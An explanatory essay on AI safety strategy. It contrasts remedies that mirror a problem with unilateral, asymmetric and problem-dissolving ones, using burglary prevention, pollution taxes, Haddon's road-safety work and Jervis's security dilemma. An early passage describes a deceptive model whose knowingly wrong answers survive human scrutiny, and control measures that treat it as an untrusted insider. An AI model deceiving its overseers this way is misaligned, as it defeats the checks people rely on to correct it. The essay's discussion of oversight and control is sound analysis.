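# Matching the remedy to the problem in AI safety, and when other strategies do better

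## What it means for a remedy to mirror its problem

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. A growing share of the work deals with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using software tools and acting with little or no human supervision.

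In many AI safety proposals, a danger is described as the lack of something, and the remedy supplies what is missing. Such a remedy is a mirroring strategy. It may well be the right one, and there is a serious case for acting on causes, but anyone who takes the remedy directly from the description of the problem may never compare it with the alternatives.

### Three pairs

The most familiar example is a race between AI developers, in which each company cuts its safety work short for fear that a rival will release first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a firm which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The result is a coordination failure, in which each company acts sensibly on its own but everyone involved ends up worse off. The mirroring remedy is an agreement to keep to the same precautions.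 Most people think such an agreement is very hard to achieve, though Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions this view. That dispute is about whether coordination is feasible, not whether it is the best remedy.

Opacity and interpretability are another pair. Opacity means that nobody can yet reliably understand a model's internal computation. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in a model, and what the model learns is spread across many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Interpretability research tries to trace this. Its methods so far rely on major simplifying assumptions and, as Bengio and colleagues warn, can mislead people who use them wrongly.

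The last pair is deception and oversight. A deceptive AI hides its aims or actions from the people who train or use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the model knows they are wrong. The mirroring remedy is oversight, meaning closer checking of what the model does, by people or by other AI systems. The paper counts deception as a form of misalignment, and its proposed strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight. The strategy also includes a second line of defence in case the training has failed, which is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can reach.

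### How a description carries its remedy

Suppose a laboratory has planned two months of safety tests for a new model. After three weeks it hears that a rival is about to launch, so it releases the model early. Criminals discover that the model will help them break into computer systems, and they use it to shut down a hospital's network.

A specialist in treaties would probably call this a coordination failure. Each laboratory would have preferred that both test for two months, but neither could risk waiting alone. The fix is a common testing period and a way to check that everyone keeps to it.

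A security engineer would start with the hospital. Its network had security weaknesses that somebody would have found sooner or later. The hospital and its software suppliers can fix such weaknesses before anyone exploits them, whatever the laboratories decide. Shah and colleagues' proposals include a similar measure, using AI to quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

A machine-learning researcher might ask instead why the model had the dangerous skill at all. Had its developers built it without that skill, the early release would have done far less damage. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning dangerous information about biological threats. Filtering may not work as well for hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill.

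All three accounts fit the facts, but they hold different things fixed. The treaty specialist takes the model and the hospital as given and changes the laboratories' timetable. The engineer takes the laboratories as given and changes the hospital, while the researcher changes the model. How each of them describes the problem largely determines which remedy they choose.

Shah and colleagues, for example, deliberately group AI risks by the remedies that suit them. Their categories are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault, and Shah and colleagues argue that these often need new norms or institutions. Classifying a race as a structural risk therefore already indicates roughly what kind of remedy one expects.

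More often, people probably don't notice the link, and there is some experimental evidence on how that happens. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city; the crime figures were identical. Of those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, against 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform. In a second experiment, with other participants, the two versions differed by a single word, and the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and the great majority pointed to the statistics. The gap vanished when participants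 supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version without the metaphor, so the word had an effect only when it described the crime.

In a later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two psychologists found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. Other researchers re-tested the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, and the matter is not settled. Even at face value, the effect is less than twenty percentage points, and most of the students who read about a virus still asked for enforcement. The participants were also lay readers answering a short questionnaire. Specialists who have worked on a problem for years may be harder to sway, or may have settled on their description long ago.

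The pattern has no agreed name or founding paper in AI safety, but others have made related arguments. In planning theory, Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies for social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that such problems have no definitive, objective solutions. In AI safety, the forum post *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong* argues that people treat such different risks as misuse, manipulation and self-improvement as one problem, insufficient control. The proposed remedy is then more oversight each time.

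### Four kinds of strategy on one housing estate

Burglary illustrates the alternatives well because one well-documented project used all of them. In 1985 burglars broke into about a quarter of the 2,280 homes on Kirkholt, a council estate in Rochdale in northern England. *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale* (Forrester, Chatterton and Pease, 1988) describes how a team of police, probation officers and academics interviewed burglars, victims and victims' neighbours, then chose its measures based on the interviews.

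When a problem is described as a lack of something, a **mirroring strategy** supplies that thing. On one housing estate, neighbours could see 70 per cent of the places where burglars had got in, but nobody had organised them to look. Described this way, the estate lacked watchfulness. A prevention project supplied it by getting the people in the six or so homes around a burgled one to agree to watch it and report anything suspicious.

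A **unilateral defensive strategy** is a protection that one actor can build and benefit from without anyone else's agreement. Locks are a simple example. *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (Breese, 2019) reports on an analysis of twenty years of crime surveys in England and Wales. Homes with window locks, strong door locks, indoor lights on a timer and outdoor lights on a timer or sensor had 49 times the protection of homes with no security. The whole set costs between £53 and £110 a home, at prices given by the Leicestershire Police and Crime Commissioner. The 49-fold figure comes from survey data, not an experiment, and households that fit such locks differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, home owners have them far more often than tenants, and the defence is unilateral only for someone who controls the door. Some defences are also ineffective.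 The same analysis found that an alarm on its own slightly raises the risk, although more than half of the burglars in the Rochdale interviews said that a visible alarm would deter them.

An **asymmetric strategy** takes much less effort or money for the defender or honest party to carry out than for the attacker or dishonest party to overcome. The Kirkholt team marked valuables with the owner's postcode. Marking a video recorder is quick and cheap, but a burglar who sells through shops or dealers, as 43 per cent of those who answered the question did, must then remove the mark or find a buyer who will not look for one. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Postcode marking shifts this balance in the householder's favour for video recorders, but not for cash.

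Many of the burglars came for cash. Households on the estate paid for gas and electricity through coin meters, so a burglar could count on finding money indoors. Thieves took meter cash in 49 per cent of burglaries, and in 27 per cent they took nothing else. The project therefore set out to replace the meters in burgled homes with token meters or other ways of paying. This is a **problem-dissolving strategy**, a redesign after which the problem no longer arises, so nothing is left to detect or manage. However, the redesign only dealt with meter theft, and burglars could still steal other things, such as video recorders.

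Forrester, Frenz and colleagues (1990), in *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project*, found that burglary on the estate fell to 40 per cent of its earlier level within five months, with no evidence that it had moved to bordering areas. It is impossible to say which of the project's measures caused the fall. The team had foreseen this, pointing out that a package of four measures can achieve its effect in fifteen ways, counting each measure alone and every combination. They accepted this uncertainty because they expected a package to prevent more burglaries than any single step. Kirkholt therefore illustrates the four kinds of strategy but does not show how they rank.

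The kinds also overlap, because each depends on a different property of a measure. Whether a defence is unilateral depends on whose consent it needs, and whether it is asymmetric depends on its costs, so a cheap window lock can be both. Removing the meters dissolved a problem, but no tenant could have done it alone because it needed the cooperation of the gas and electricity boards. Mirroring is the easiest of the four labels to misapply, since anyone can reword a problem to fit a favourite remedy and say, for example, that Kirkholt suffered from a lack of cashless payment. The label is useful only if it refers to the description people gave before they had the remedy in mind. The four kinds are a working tool for the comparisons that follow, and no established classification sorts safety strategies in this way.

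### Why no strategy wins everywhere

Choosing a strategy would be easier if one kind dominated the others. In decision analysis, option A dominates option B if A does at least as well as B in every possible situation and better in at least one. If v(A, s) is how well A does in situation s, this means that v(A, s) ≥ v(B, s) for every s, and v(A, s) > v(B, s) for at least one s.

The figures below are invented. They show how many of ten attempted burglaries locks and neighbour watch would each prevent on an estate like Kirkholt.

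| Situation | Locks | Neighbour watch |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at home, sound door frames | 7 | 5 |
| Neighbours out, sound door frames | 7 | 0 |
| Neighbours at home, weak door frames | 2 | 5 |

Locks dominate if we consider only the top two rows, but not once we include the bottom row. The bottom row is realistic. In 22 per cent of the Kirkholt burglaries, the intruder got in just by pushing on the door, and Forrester and colleagues concluded that good locks on the existing frames would not achieve much.

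One unfavourable row is enough to break dominance, and each added situation makes such a row more likely. If a coin toss decided which of two options did better in each situation, the chance that the same option would come out ahead every time would be one in four for three situations and one in 512 for ten. Real outcomes are not random, but remedies do tend to have different weak points. Cost also makes dominance less likely, because a weak measure may be cheaper than a strong one. The British government's manual for comparing policy options, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), applies the test to criteria rather than situations and states, "In practice, dominance is rare."

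The manual also explains that the test settles so little because it makes no assumption about how much each criterion matters. Choosing between locks and neighbour watch requires knowing how common the case in each row is. If neighbours are always at home, locks prevent more burglaries when fewer than two in five homes have weak door frames, and neighbour watch prevents more when the share is higher. For AI, the conditions that determine which strategy does better include whether rivals can check that the others are keeping their promises, whether an attacker can study a defence and find a way around it, and how much speed or capability a developer gives up by choosing the safer design.

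## The case for matching the remedy to the cause

The best general argument for a mirroring strategy comes from economics. Many economists hold that when one thing in an economy goes wrong, the government should correct it and leave the rest alone, because a less direct measure causes problems of its own. They call this the principle of targeting. Jan Tinbergen laid part of the groundwork in 1952 by showing that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. Jagdish Bhagwati developed the principle for international trade, and in 1985 Avinash Dixit applied it, under that name, to taxes on pollution.

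### A tax on smoke or a tax on cloth

A hypothetical factory produces 100 rolls of cloth and emits 100 tonnes of smoke each week. Each tonne does $10 of damage in the surrounding town, or $1,000 a week in all, and the owner pays for none of it. A filter would remove the smoke for $4 a tonne, or $400 a week, leaving the town, factory included, $600 a week better off. But the owner would bear all of the cost and get none of the benefit, so the factory has no filter.

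If the government taxes smoke at $10 a tonne, the owner must either pay $1,000 in tax or spend $400 on the filter. The owner fits the filter, and the town gains its $600.

A tax of $10 on each roll of cloth gives the owner no reason to fit a filter, even though each roll comes with a tonne of smoke. The filter would cost $400 and leave the tax unchanged. The only way to pay less tax is to make less cloth. Suppose the factory earns a profit of $5 on each of 20 rolls and $25 on each of the other 80. The tax makes the 20 rolls unprofitable, so the owner stops making them. That prevents $200 of damage and sacrifices $100 of profit, for a net gain of $100. (The $800 of tax on the remaining rolls only moves money from the owner to the government.) A tax of $30 a roll would be worse than no tax, because the factory would close and the town would lose $2,100 of profit to prevent $1,000 of damage.

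The town began with too much smoke, and the tax on cloth leaves it with most of that smoke and too little cloth. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, compare this kind of policy to acupuncture with a fork. Their example is a government that uses import tariffs to solve a domestic problem, such as an industry that produces too little. A tariff raises the industry's output, but it also raises the price to buyers, who then buy less than they should. A production subsidy would raise output without that side effect.

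*The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati, 1969) collects results of this kind for four faults in a trading economy. In each case, the best policy is a tax or subsidy on the activity where the fault lies.

| Fault | Best place for a tax or subsidy | Helps, but less | Does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country is big enough to sway world prices, but its traders ignore this | Trade | Production, consumption, or labour and capital | |
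| Production has a side effect that producers do not pay for | Production | Trade, or labour and capital | Consumption |
| Sellers charge buyers a uniform premium over cost | Consumption | Trade | Production, or labour and capital |
| Industries pay different wages for the same work | Labour and capital | Production, then trade | Consumption |

The third column shows that indirect measures often do some good. Bhagwati derived those rankings for small taxes and subsidies, and the $30 tax on cloth shows how a large one can go wrong. The measures in the fourth column can do more harm than the table suggests. If the fault lies in production, a consumption tax of any real size leaves the country worse off than no policy at all, because it distorts what people buy without correcting the original fault. The first row shows that no instrument is wrong for every problem. A tariff is a clumsy way to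 help a domestic industry, but it is the direct remedy when the fault lies in trade itself.

Finding the source can take some care. The factory's source is the smoke, since a filter can separate it from the cloth. Someone who applied the second row without thinking might tax the factory's production, which means taxing cloth, one step removed from the source. That tax would be correct if every roll of cloth inevitably came with a tonne of smoke.

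### Does the principle hold when there are other taxes?

The factory's town has only one problem and no other taxes. Real governments also tax wages and sales to pay for public services, and those taxes distort people's choices too. Earlier economists, among them Agnar Sandmo, had found that pollution should affect only the tax on the polluting good, but they had shown this only for particular sets of taxes. Kopczuk (2003), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, proved a much more general version. As long as the government can tax the polluting good directly, it does not matter which other taxes it has. The best tax on the polluting good is

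t = t_P + s, where t_P = −v_X / μ.

Here v_X is the harm that one more unit does to everyone's welfare, written as a negative number, and μ is the value of an extra dollar of public revenue. So t_P is the damage in dollars, and economists call a tax at this rate a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The other term, s, is the ordinary tax the government would put on the good to raise revenue if the good did no harm. In the factory's town, v_X is −10. If an extra dollar of revenue is worth a dollar, the Pigouvian tax is $10 a tonne. If it is worth $1.25, because other taxes do harm for every dollar they raise, the Pigouvian tax is $8, which is still twice the cost of the filter.

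This result means the government can correct the pollution with one tax, then set all its other taxes by the usual rules, taking account only of the new price and the extra revenue. Kopczuk notes that the two steps interact, so officials may not know the right Pigouvian rate until they have solved the whole problem. He also notes that the result may fail where people evade or avoid the tax, or where it is expensive to administer.

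Liu and Shiell (2011), in *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?*, argue that the division of labour is illusory because the value of public revenue, μ, depends on the amount of pollution, so pollution also affects the tax on clean goods. They also argue that splitting a tax into two terms shows little, since the first term can be almost any number if the second always corrects it. A tax of $7 equals a $10 tax less a $3 subsidy, but it also equals a $20 tax less a $13 subsidy.

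Liu and Shiell's most interesting objection is that targeting might appear to succeed because it gives the government one more instrument, whatever that instrument is aimed at. Adding an emissions tax to existing taxes can hardly make the best available policy worse, because the government could set the new tax at zero. To test the objection, they allowed the government only one tax, which had to raise a fixed sum and also deal with pollution. It could fall uniformly on all three goods in their model or on the emissions of the two dirty ones. They drew market sizes and the dirtiness of the goods at random 1,000 times, and repeated this for six levels of damage per unit of emissions.

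| Damage per unit of emissions | Draws in which the uniform tax was better | Draws in which the emissions tax was better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 199 |
| 3 | 646 | 354 |
| 5 | 588 | 412 |
| 10 | 408 | 592 |
| 20 | 244 | 756 |
| 50 | 92 | 908 |

The emissions tax does badly at the top of the table because it falls on only two markets, so it generally needs a higher rate than a broader tax to raise the same sum. In this model, the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. When pollution does little damage, that loss outweighs the benefit of cleaner air.

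Two features of the test favour the uniform tax. Liu and Shiell assume that emissions rise and fall in proportion to output, so their producers can't cut emissions by fitting a filter instead of producing less. In the factory example, the filter accounts for the whole difference between a gain of $600 and a gain of $100. They also use a single tax to pursue two targets, although Tinbergen's rule already implies that one instrument will not usually hit both. Even so, their result narrows the principle. There is a strong case for adding a direct remedy to the measures already in place, and a weaker one for choosing it over an indirect remedy when there is money or political support for only one.

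### How many responses a remedy needs

A second argument that may seem to favour mirroring comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite outside disturbances. Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to offset.

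A gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. The weather may be cold, mild or hot, and the gardener can turn on the heater, do nothing or open the vents. Three responses are enough for three kinds of weather. If the vents jam, only two responses are left, and the temperature will be wrong in at least one kind of weather. More generally, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and any single response produces a different outcome for each disturbance, then no way of choosing responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With nine kinds of weather and three responses, the greenhouse will have at least three different temperatures.

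The law is only about numbers, so it does not imply that a remedy must resemble its problem, or that a complicated problem needs an equally complicated remedy. A heater is nothing like frost, and the gardener's three responses could take any form as long as each one offset the right weather. The part of the law that applies to choosing a strategy resembles Tinbergen's rule. When several problems have separate causes, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others, a single remedy will leave most of them unsolved.

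The condition about different outcomes is also easy to overlook. If one response gives a good result against many disturbances, the regulator needs far fewer responses. Ashby contrasted two ways to survive an attack. A fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with the right parry, so the fencer's skill must be as varied as the opponent's. A tortoise has a shell, which stops many kinds of attack without the tortoise knowing which one is coming. The law is therefore not a general reason to prefer remedies tailored to each threat, and it supports using a single broad defence where a good one is available.

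### When one fault is out of reach

The principle of targeting assumes that somebody can act on the source. Suppose nobody can measure the factory's smoke, and inspectors can see that the chimney has a filter but not whether the owner runs it. A tax on smoke is then impossible. An order to fit a filter achieves nothing, because the $4 a tonne is the cost of running it and the owner will leave it switched off.

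The tax on cloth, a poor choice before, is now the best policy left. According to Costinot and Werning's formula for such cases, the right tax on an indirect target is the harm per unit of the real problem, multiplied by how much the real problem changes when the indirect target changes by one unit. Each roll of cloth brings one tonne of smoke, so the tax should be $10 × 1 = $10 a roll, and the town gains $100. If the smoke came from coal, and two tonnes of coal made one tonne of smoke, the government could tax coal at $10 × ½ = $5 a tonne. The designer of an indirect measure must therefore know how closely its target tracks the real problem, while a direct tax on smoke requires only an estimate of the damage.

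A fault that nobody can correct also changes the right way to treat all the others. Suppose the government introduced the $10 tax on cloth long ago for some forgotten reason, and a reformer wants to abolish it. The reformer can appeal to the principle of targeting, because the tax distorts the market for cloth and abolishing it removes that distortion at the source. The factory would then make 20 more rolls and earn $100 of profit on them. This would be a good reform in a town without smoke, but here the extra rolls also cause $200 of damage, so the town ends up $100 worse off.

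Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the general point in *The General Theory of Second Best*, published in 1956. When one of several conditions for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting the rest is no longer generally best and may make matters worse. Bhagwati includes a version of this among his seven propositions. In his examples, a country where production has a harmful side effect still gains by reducing an unneeded consumption tax, but it may lose by reducing a tariff. Even economic growth can do harm when a fault persists. A country that sells much of the world's supply of a good may become poorer by expanding production, because the extra exports drive down the price it receives.

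The theory of the second best shows that the direct remedy is not guaranteed to be best when another fault remains. It does not show that indirect remedies are better or that partial reforms usually fail. It gives no general rule for choosing another remedy, so anyone who departs from the direct one has to show how the remaining fault interacts with the one under repair, and how large the effect is. The effect may be very small. Costinot and Werning consider a government that wants to help workers who lose out to imports but can redistribute income only through an income tax. In theory, it should then use tariffs as well. Using estimates of how Chinese competition affected American wages, they calculated that the best tariff on Chinese goods was 0.07 per cent.

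They also point out that the most direct remedy depends on who is acting. A country can tax its own carbon emissions but not a foreign factory's, so its most direct remedy for emissions abroad is a tariff on the goods whose production causes them. The same difficulty arises in AI safety when the source of a danger is a rival's decision or a model's hidden aims.

### Cause and resemblance

The argument for targeting favors remedies that address a problem's cause, and a remedy can match the description of a problem without doing so. Someone who says that a town lacks clean air may propose an air purifier for every home, while someone who says that smoke lacks a price will propose taxing it. Both remedies are mirroring strategies, but the purifiers don't stop the smoke at its source. They may still be the better choice if they are cheap enough, and the physician William Haddon objected to the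 idea that a remedy should address the most important cause. The principle of targeting, however, supports only the tax, and that support depends on evidence that the chimney's owner emits smoke because it costs nothing, not on how the complaint is worded.

People still often seem to go by resemblance. In their 1996 essay *Like Goes with Like*, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Kenneth Savitsky argued that people expect an effect to look like its cause and a cure to look like the disease. Healers once gave ground-up bats to patients with poor eyesight, in the mistaken belief that bats see especially well, and fed asthmatics the lungs of foxes, which were famous for their stamina. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress, which seems a fitting cause for a churning, burning stomach, but the main cause turned out to be a bacterium, and the cure an antibiotic. These examples were selected,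 so they show that the mistake happens but not how often. Resemblance is also not always misleading. A vaccine resembles the disease it prevents, although the reason to trust it is that trials show it works.

The experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus tested something similar under more controlled conditions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, and everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. Other participants later proposed remedies for crime that tended to follow the same pattern, with a difference of 18 percentage points in the first experiment.

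A later experiment suggests that a description can also affect what people try to find out. The psychologists asked 178 people to choose whether to investigate the police, the prisons, education or the economy before advising the city. Of those who read that crime was a beast, 40 per cent chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. When the metaphor came at the end of the text instead of the beginning, it made no difference to what people chose. If this holds outside the laboratory, an early description could persist because people would mainly collect evidence about the remedy it suggests.

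Other researchers have had trouble finding the basic effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* reports four experiments by Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version, in which crime was simply "a problem", and asked participants to rank five measures. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three had only about a one in four chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth, with 1,026 people, was large enough to test for one. In two of the experiments, participants ranked the measures both before and after reading. Reading about crime shifted their rankings toward enforcement, whatever the wording. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average in the first American experiment rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

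Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had placed it at 59 in 2011 but at 37 by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest of the four experiments with new data of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0 per cent of those who read about a beast and 29.6 per cent of those who read about a virus. The same data had shown the opposite pattern under the old coding, so the result is weak evidence for either side.

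Their other new experiment avoids this problem, because its 521 participants chose only between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read about a virus. The difference is only just statistically significant and is less than half the size of the original one. In 2011 the two psychologists had written that a metaphor could divide people more than party politics does. In the new experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

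A German replication is also inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, asked 115 people for their own proposals, as in the first American experiment. About a quarter of the answers gave equal weight to reform and enforcement. Without those answers, the beast metaphor led to more enforcement proposals, on a test that looked for a difference only in the expected direction. With those answers included, as in the original study, the difference was no longer significant.

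Together, these studies suggest that the metaphor has a real but small effect, probably well under ten percentage points, so a single word is unlikely to explain why whole research programmes in AI safety mirror the problems they address. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review that Thibodeau co-wrote, call the effects of framing powerful but "not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue. Anyone who favours a mirroring remedy can do this by describing the problem another way, for example as smoke without a price instead of a town without clean air. If the favoured remedy changes with the description, its supporters still have to show that it acts on the cause.

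## The case for defences that one actor can build alone

William Haddon, who led the American government's road safety agency, thought that even a correct account of a problem's causes is a poor guide to where to act. In *Why the Issue Is Loss Reduction Rather than Only Crash Prevention*, Haddon (1970) saw no reason why priorities for reducing harm on the roads "must parallel the rank of causes". Suppose that alcohol contributes to 60 of every 100 deaths on a road. A campaign that prevents one in ten of those deaths saves 6 lives. A guardrail that prevents one in five of all the deaths saves 20, although few people would name the lack of a guardrail as the main cause of any of those deaths.

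The real figures for drink-driving were about that high. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cited American research finding that half to three-quarters of drivers who apparently caused their own fatal crashes had been drinking. They still wanted to prioritise whatever would reduce injuries most. An airbag or a good guardrail works whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road.

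Car crashes have many causes, but most of the injuries happen because a body stops too quickly. The body can also withstand harder stops than people had assumed. John Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about 20 times the acceleration of gravity, without permanent injury. Better protection inside the car could therefore save many people in crashes that nobody had prevented.

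### Ten ways to reduce the harm from traffic

Haddon listed ten strategies for injuries and later extended the list to hazards of every kind. His *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) gives the general version. The right-hand column below applies it to road traffic, using some of his own examples.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Close a shopping street to cars |
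| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower the speed limit (at 40 km/h a car has 36 per cent less energy of motion than at 50) |
| 3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists | Fit parking brakes, so that cars do not roll downhill |
| 4. Change how fast or where the hazard is released | Fit brakes that slow a car gradually |
| 5. Separate people from it in time or space | Build footbridges |
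| 6. Put a barrier in between | Put up guardrails |
| 7. Change the hazard's basic qualities | Use roadside poles that break off when a car hits them |
| 8. Make people more resistant | Treat osteoporosis, which weakens bones |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Send an ambulance crew that can stop heavy bleeding |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Provide surgery and physiotherapy |

The first strategy dissolves the problem. Most of the others leave the hazard in place and protect people from it, and a planner can use them without fully understanding why drivers crash. Haddon pointed out that a city can purify its water without knowing which germs would otherwise reach its people. Officials can also move residents away from a fire at a chemical plant before anyone knows what is burning.

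A defence close to the person it protects requires less knowledge of how the harm arises, because many different routes to harm pass through it. An indirect tax on pollution, by contrast, works well only if its designer knows how closely use of the taxed good tracks the amount of smoke. The defence still requires some knowledge of the threat, since boiling water, for example, kills germs but does not remove lead.

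Haddon warned that his list is an aid to thinking, not a formula for what to do in a particular case. A city may use it to think of footbridges and ambulances, but still has to find out what each would cost and how many people it would save. Baker and Haddon rejected the common saying that a measure is worthwhile if it saves one life, because the same money might save several lives elsewhere. They added that good evaluations of safety measures were rare, so most decisions had rested on what seemed reasonable.

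### Measures that work without continued cooperation

Haddon also distinguished active measures, which require people to keep doing something, from passive ones, which protect people without action on their part. Boiling water at home is an active measure, and purifying a city's water supply is a passive one. Many measures fall between the two.

His best example is polio. Before there was a vaccine, officials closed swimming pools to keep children away from the virus. This was reasonable for a disease that spread through contact, but it worked only as long as families changed their behaviour. Vaccination acts later, after the virus has reached the child, and was far more effective. It is not fully passive, because somebody has to take the child to a clinic, but it is easier to get families to make a few visits than to change their behaviour every summer.

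Seat belts show how hard it can be to get people to keep cooperating. Baker and Haddon described a test of a television campaign in an American community with two cable networks, only one of which showed the advertisements. Belt use did not rise, and a national version would have cost about $7 million. Warning buzzers in 1972 models had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. In 1974 manufacturers introduced a lock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had dealt with their belts. About half of drivers whose cars had the lock wore belts, compared with a quarter of other drivers.

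The lock doubled belt use but still left half of drivers unprotected, which is why Baker and Haddon preferred airbags. Active measures can work, since wearing belts later became normal in many countries, mostly after governments made it compulsory. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, nevertheless thought Haddon's preference had held up well. They wrote that passive measures do not depend on what people know, whether they want to change or whether they behave correctly every time.

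By this standard an agreement between AI developers is an active measure, since it protects people only while every developer keeps to it. But a passive measure is not always unilateral. Purified water, for example, requires a city to build the works, whereas a household can boil its own water without asking anyone. A unilateral defence is most attractive when it is also passive, because one actor can install it and its effect does not then depend on anyone's good behaviour.

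### When one side's safety does not threaten the other

Unlike a natural hazard such as ice, a state responds to its neighbour's army. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines what this means for countries that would all prefer peace. The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy threatened any other country with a coast or colonies.

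Jervis, a political scientist, argued that the security dilemma is much weaker under two conditions. The first is that defence is cheaper than attack. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of a rival's new forces by spending 50 cents. If the rival spends $100 million, the state offsets this with $50 million, and the rival, alarmed in turn, adds $25 million. Each round is half the size of the last, so the total never goes above $200 million. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the rounds instead grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and the arms race has no natural end.

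The second condition is that other states can tell defence from attack. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade, so a peaceful state can show its intentions by relying on them. An aggressor has to buy different weapons, which gives its neighbours some warning. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look the same** | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time; most of history is closest to this |
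| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may still succeed | The safest case: peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

Jervis wrote that if defence has a big enough advantage, and states are of roughly equal size, aggression becomes next to impossible and the lack of a world government "relatively unimportant". In this safest case, states have much less need for agreement, and they do not have to trust each other or even talk.

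Jervis also thought that defence makes agreement easier to reach. A state can risk cooperating first if it would survive a rival's cheating, but not if a surprise attack would destroy it. If everyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a ban on the offensive ones is an obvious deal. His argument therefore counts against treating defence and coordination as rival strategies for AI, because a world with stronger defences can tolerate weaker treaties.

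It is hard to know which case one is in. Before 1914, European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, and they behaved as the top left of the table predicts. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to defence. In Jervis's view, Europe would have been in the safest case if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that missiles costing $20,000 could stop tanks costing $500,000, but later work cast doubt on this. Estimates of the balance between attack and defence for AI are unlikely to be more reliable, because most of the weapons and defences involved do not exist yet.

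### Defensive technology as a programme

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, bases a general view of technology on similar reasoning. He introduced it as d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Differential means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and false information, provided that they do not give more power to a central authority.

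Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for combining defence, decentralisation and progress by describing what happens when one is missing. If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by promising protection. If they build defences but put one authority in charge, that authority may become the danger. If they want defence and decentralisation but try to stop progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever quietly cheats gets ahead. He also argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, citing Switzerland as an example of how geography affects politics.

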